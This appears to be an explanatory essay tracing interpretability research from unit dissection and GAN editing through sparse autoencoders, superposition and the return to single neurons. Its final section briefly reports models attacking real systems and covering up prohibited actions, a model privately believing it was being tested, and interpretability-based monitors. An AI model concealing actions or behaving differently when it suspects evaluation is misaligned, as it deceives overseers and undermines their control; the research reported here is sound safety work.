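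Most recent work has moved from units to directions, usually because many units are polysemantic. They respond to several unrelated things, so switching one off can disturb more than the target. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) gives this reason for switching off learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's output from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time.

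Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), including Bau, provide the most useful comparison in *One-Step is Enough*. They describe their interventions as similar to those of *GAN Dissection*, but on features instead of units. They generated pairs of images from prompts that differed in one respect, such as a leopard on a rock and a bird on a rock, and moved either features or units from one image into the other. Units did better at changing one object into another when large changes to the image were acceptable. Features did better for colour, material, style and content. There was no clear difference for the other kinds of edit, and nothing worked well for changing a pose.

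Surkov and colleagues moved 40 to 640 of the 20,480 features in the four blocks of the network that they studied. When they moved units instead, they moved from 12,800 to all 204,800 of the units in those blocks. Far fewer features than units therefore seem to be needed, although the comparison doesn't show how well 20 carefully chosen units would do. Features also weren't more powerful, since copying over the whole difference between the two images' activations, without using features, was highly effective too.

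The nearest successor to GANPaint is Paint With Ember, which the interpretability company Goodfire released in 2025 for the diffusion model SDXL Turbo. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* explains that the user paints with weighted groups of features because single features are often too fine-grained to produce an object. A blend of features for eyes, fur and so on gives a convincing cat's head, while the blend's strongest feature alone gives an odd creature that isn't clearly a cat. Bau and colleagues needed 20 units per concept, apparently for a similar reason.

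A single feature can produce much of the desired change in attributes such as colour and material. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that interpreting a feature doesn't establish that it can control the image, and they test this on 1,000 edits such as making a dress red. They choose a feature by comparing the requested text with the image patches that activate the feature most, which is close to choosing it by its label, and then add its direction inside the dress. With the best dictionaries, this achieved 78% to 86% of the improvement from a reference direction computed with access to the desired result. Better control of the target did not reliably leave the rest of the picture more intact.

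That experiment has the same central question as the church experiment and shares one of its weaknesses. Xu and colleagues use the same image-and-text model, SigLIP 2, both to select the feature and to score the edit. They also choose the strength of each edit by that score, which biases the totals upward.

Other researchers have intervened on components larger than single units. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about an image from the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 while the image is still forming. They used its answers to rank 1,375 components, mostly attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, by their influence on attributes such as the colour of a door. Swapping the top four components between two generations changed the attribute in 56% of cases, compared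 with 7.5% for four random components. Swapping the top 32 changed it in 86%, compared with 12.5% for 32 random ones. An AI judge decided which swaps had worked, and no one compared its judgments with those of people.

*DreamReader* (2026) describes interpretability methods for diffusion models as fragmented and tied to particular designs. But the language model that Yamamoto and colleagues trained can identify what a layer holds before anyone intervenes, which the church experiment could not do. Early in the image generation process, it answered questions about details that were still blurred or invisible in the partly formed image. A similar model for the church generator could check whether layer 4 holds information about a wall behind a tree, although finding it there would not prove that the later layers use it.

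## What mechanistic interpretability took from this work

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour through the causal effects of its internal parts. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term for the Circuits project, which began in March 2020 with the essay *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020). Bau and colleagues published their PNAS paper six months later, so only their earlier work could have influenced the essay.

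That influence looks modest. In the essay, Olah and colleagues cite *Network Dissection* from 2017 and the 2014 study in which crowd workers named units, apparently only to support the remark that "there's even a small literature" on meaningful neurons. They don't use overlap scores or cite *GAN Dissection*.

Olah and colleagues also used a different method, studying InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, largely by reading the weights between its units. One family of units detects curves, each at its own angle. They showed that such a unit gets positive weights from simpler curve detectors, laid out along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. When they set the weights by hand according to that rule, the resulting units behaved much like the originals. Bau and colleagues find out what a unit responds to and what fails without it, but not how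 earlier layers produce that response. The two groups mainly share the belief that single units are worth studying closely.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) cites the 2017 paper as early evidence that units align with recognizable concepts. Bau co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

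### The causal test

According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), researchers use "mechanistic interpretability" in at least four senses. Two are cultural and refer to a community of researchers or to the whole field. The broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow technical sense requires a causal claim about how intermediate representations turn input into output, so it excludes studies that only correlate a unit's activity with certain inputs.

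Under the narrow definition, the 2017 labels are not mechanistic, because an overlap score is a correlation. The ski resort and church experiments do qualify, because they change units and measure the effect on the output. Some researchers now favour a still narrower definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. The experiments would not meet it, because nobody traced how pixels produce the activity of a snow unit.

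Morcos and colleagues were already removing units by 2018, so the field didn't necessarily learn the method from Bau. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a separate line of research on language models, from about the same years, that often checked its findings about single neurons by intervening on them. They also observe that current work labeled "mechanistic" rarely mentions causality. The PNAS paper therefore meets the strict definition better than some of the research with that label.

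### Labels in free text

Network dissection can only label units with concepts from its list, so it labeled a unit for horizontal lines "crosswalk". Evan Hernandez, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues, including Bau and Torralba, removed the list in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced a method called MILAN. Like network dissection, MILAN first collects the images that activate a unit most strongly and masks everything outside the active regions. A captioning model, trained on descriptions that people wrote for thousands of units, then proposes phrases for what the regions have in common.

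The most probable phrase is often too vague, so MILAN picks the description *d* that is most specific to the unit's regions *E*:

$$\text{label} = \arg\max_d \left[\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)\right]$$

The second term penalizes phrases that would suit almost any unit. Suppose the captioning model gives "animal" a probability of 20% for these regions and 10% in general, while "dog's snout" gets 5% for these regions and 0.1% in general. MILAN chooses "dog's snout" even though "animal" is more probable, because "dog's snout" is 50 times as likely as usual and "animal" is only twice as likely.

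*CLIP-Dissect* (2023), by Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng, labels units without any hand labeling. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to score a large set of images against thousands of words. It then gives each unit the word whose scores most closely track the unit's activity. However, CLIP-Dissect compares whole images, while network dissection compares positions within them. If snow and skis nearly always appear in the same photographs, CLIP-Dissect can hardly distinguish a snow unit from a ski unit.

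Both methods observe a unit without testing the label. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), Tamar Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, again including Torralba, used an AI agent, MAIA, to test labels. MAIA looks at the images that activate a unit most, forms a hypothesis, generates or edits images to test it, and revises the label if the unit doesn't respond as predicted. For instance, if a unit seems to detect ties, MAIA can generate images of a man in a suit with and without a tie.

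#### Scoring the new labels

More open-ended labels are harder to score because no one has marked in advance where a concept like "dog's snout" appears. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues described 19 evaluation methods in one mathematical framework and tested their metrics with two checks. One check randomly deletes half of the marks for a correct concept, and the other adds marks. The overlap score passed both checks.

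If a unit is active exactly where its concept is marked, removing half the marks lowers the overlap score from 1 to 0.5. The unit is still active at 100% of the places that remain marked, so a metric based on that share does not change. Judging a unit by its top images misses the opposite error, a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for the unit that responds to cats and dogs.

Several popular metrics failed at least one check. One was the difference between a unit's average activity with and without the concept, a variant of which the MAIA team used. Another was correlation computed on a sample of top-activating and random inputs, a common method for language models. Oikarinen and colleagues treat passing the checks as necessary but not sufficient. Researchers have often tested the newer, more flexible labels less strictly than Bau and colleagues tested theirs in 2017.

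### From units to weights

The clearest direct influence was on Bau's own work on editing. Turning on door units changes only the image being generated. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), Bau, Steven Liu and colleagues changed the generator's weights instead, so that the edit applied to every image it made afterwards. For example, a user could paste a tree onto the top of one tower, and the generator would then put trees on other towers.

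They treat a layer's weights *W* as a memory that stores pairs of patterns. A key *k* describes a location, such as the top of a tower, and a value *v* describes what the layer should output there. For the pairs already in memory, *Wk* ≈ *v*. The edit adds a new pair (*k\**, *v\**) and disturbs the old ones as little as possible:

$$\min_{W'} \lVert V - W'K \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k^* = v^*$$

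Here the columns of *K* and *V* are the old keys and values. The solution has a simple form:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{T}, \qquad C = KK^{T}$$

The matrix *C* records which key patterns are common, and using its inverse makes the edit affect them less. The vector Λ is chosen so that the new key-value pair holds exactly. In the simplest case, where *C* is the identity matrix and *k\** = (1, 0), the key (0, 1) gives the same output as before, while the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. An edit can therefore also affect anything whose key resembles the target's.

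Kevin Meng, Bau and colleagues applied this equation to language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Language models have no convolutional filters, so their units are the activations between the two weight matrices of each feed-forward layer, which most authors call neurons. Meng et al. treated the second matrix as the memory. The key represents a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and they searched for a value that makes the model state a new fact, such as that the tower is in Rome.

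To decide which layer to edit, they corrupted the words that name the subject so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activity at one layer and one word at a time, and measured how much this recovered the right answer. Restoring the middle feed-forward layers at the last word of the subject had a strong effect. This method resembles forcing units on in the generator, and it has a similar weakness. The restored values come from a normal run, but the activity around them is corrupted, so the model may never produce this combination in normal use.

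The edits worked better than the explanation behind them. Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the restoration results barely predict which layer is best to edit. Successfully changing a fact by editing a layer is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact there. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing* (2023), Roi Cohen, Eden Biran and colleagues found that edited models often failed to update other facts that depended on the edited one. A model might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and still give directions to it from another Paris landmark.

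More recent experiments on single units help explain why. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units, and that these units generally represent related concepts. In a companion post on safety applications, they find that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide it rather than remove it. Similarly, the ski resort experiment shows that the classifier can no longer give the answer, but not that it has lost everything it knew about ski resorts.

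### From units to directions

*Zoom In* gave the best-known example of the problem with labelling single units. One unit of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no common property to explain this. Network dissection would give such a polysemantic unit one label at most. The problem gets worse when researchers trace connections between units, because two connected units with five meanings each have 25 possible links between meanings, all sharing one weight.

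Olah and colleagues also described a circuit that seemed to show how such mixtures arise. A unit in one layer detected cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal spread over several units that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition, and suggested that the network could use fewer units by storing cars in dog units because cars and dogs seldom appear together.

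Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can do this. Their network squeezes a list of features *x* into a smaller number of values *h* and then tries to recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When features are active most of the time, the network keeps only the most important ones, one per dimension. When features are rarely active, it keeps more features than it has dimensions.

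For example, a network can store two features in a single value *h* if one has weight 1 and the other −1, with *b* = 0. If only the first is active, at strength 0.8, then *h* = 0.8. The network recovers 0.8 for the first feature, and ReLU turns the −0.8 for the second into zero. The method fails only when both are active, because they cancel. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, both are active on 0.01%, whereas storing only one feature would lose the other on 1%.

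#### Why the rotation test still holds

In the 2017 rotation test, units matched far more concepts than random mixtures of units did. This result is compatible with superposition, and Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect it. Functions such as ReLU act on each unit separately, so features have some tendency to align with units. They call this a privileged basis. It makes alignment more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

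A random direction has no such advantage. In a layer of 256 units, its cosine similarity with any particular feature is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match. Individual units can easily match a feature better than that and still match it less closely than learned combinations of units like Fong and Vedaldi's.

The rotated layer also shows that units can be polysemantic without superposition, because rotation makes each unit a blend of the original units but adds no features to the layer. Finding a polysemantic unit therefore doesn't establish that the network has more features than dimensions.

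#### Learning the directions

If features outnumber units, researchers need a way to find the directions that represent the features. Elhage and colleagues proposed learning an "overcomplete" set of directions, which has more directions than the layer has units. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested a sparse autoencoder on synthetic data with known features, and it recovered those features almost exactly. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues then reported success on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

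A basic sparse autoencoder computes feature strengths *f* from a layer's activity *h*, rebuilds the activity as *ĥ*, and learns by minimizing

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second rewards using few features at a time. The formula doesn't include human concepts, so researchers still have to label and test each feature. They follow almost the same steps as in the PNAS paper: they find the inputs that activate a feature, name what those inputs share, then switch the feature off or force it on. But the features belong to a second network that only approximates the first, so removing every labelled feature can't reveal anything the copy leaves out.

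Poor results with units made this drawback seem acceptable. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,000 units in a version of GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7%, accounted for more than half of the variation in their unit's activity, according to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*.

### The return to single units

In October 2026, Cammarata, a *Zoom In* co-author who works at Goodfire, withdrew that paper's central example. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the car circuit was a misreading. The car signal does spread into dog units, but superposition would also require a later unit to read the combination back out, and none does. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping the size and training data the same. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the units in the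 last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Smaller versions had units for broader concepts, such as one for all cars, rather than units that mixed unrelated things.

This removes the main evidence that an image classifier stores extra features, although the toy models still do. It also suggests that Bau and colleagues' choice to study single units was more reasonable than it seemed for most of the intervening six years.

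For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a unit's activity, since these units can be strongly active in both directions. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as one job. The top 1% threshold in Bau et al. raised a similar problem.

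Tigges and colleagues tested the claim on another model from the same family, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides many of its units into groups called experts and uses only some experts on each token (a word or part of one). They had AI agents describe each unit they studied. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activate a unit from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is lenient because random text seldom contains anything close to the concept, so even an overly broad description would do well.

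Another of their tests is much stricter. They replaced a unit's output with values that a model predicted from the description alone, and measured how much of the damage from removing the output this repaired. In the range where units are strongly active, it repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Bau and colleagues tested whether a unit matters and whether its label fits, while this experiment tests whether the label captures the part of the unit's activity that matters.

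Tigges et al. also zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the units' activations in the chosen experts, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units but more units in total.

| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Units needed per token |
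|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Despite these counts, each unit may still be easy to interpret on its own, but nobody can read an explanation with 286,000 parts. Bau and colleagues could describe a ski resort with 20 units partly because they examined one class at a time in a single layer.

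Shone and Dunlap avoid part of the dispute by labelling a unit according to what it contributes to the output rather than what activates it. One unit in Llama 3.1 looks polysemantic because it responds to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by their contributions, units added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The approach somewhat resembles the labelling of units in the church generator, where a label names what the unit helps to draw.

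Single units also have practical uses. Shone and Dunlap tested chosen units on safety tasks and found that they generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The units were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

### Priorities at the large laboratories

While this argument continues, two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were replacing ambitious reverse-engineering with problems where they can measure progress directly. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

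Lindsey gives practical reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. Models have also attacked real systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions, and investigators need to know what was happening inside them at the time.

One of the tools for this also produces labels, but for a model's internal activity as a whole instead of for individual units. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one language model to put another model's internal activity into words, and a second to rebuild the activity from that description. A description scores well if the rebuilt activity is close to the original. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but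 didn't say so.

The training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than truthful explanations, so a description could read well and still mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, including changing the prompt. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.
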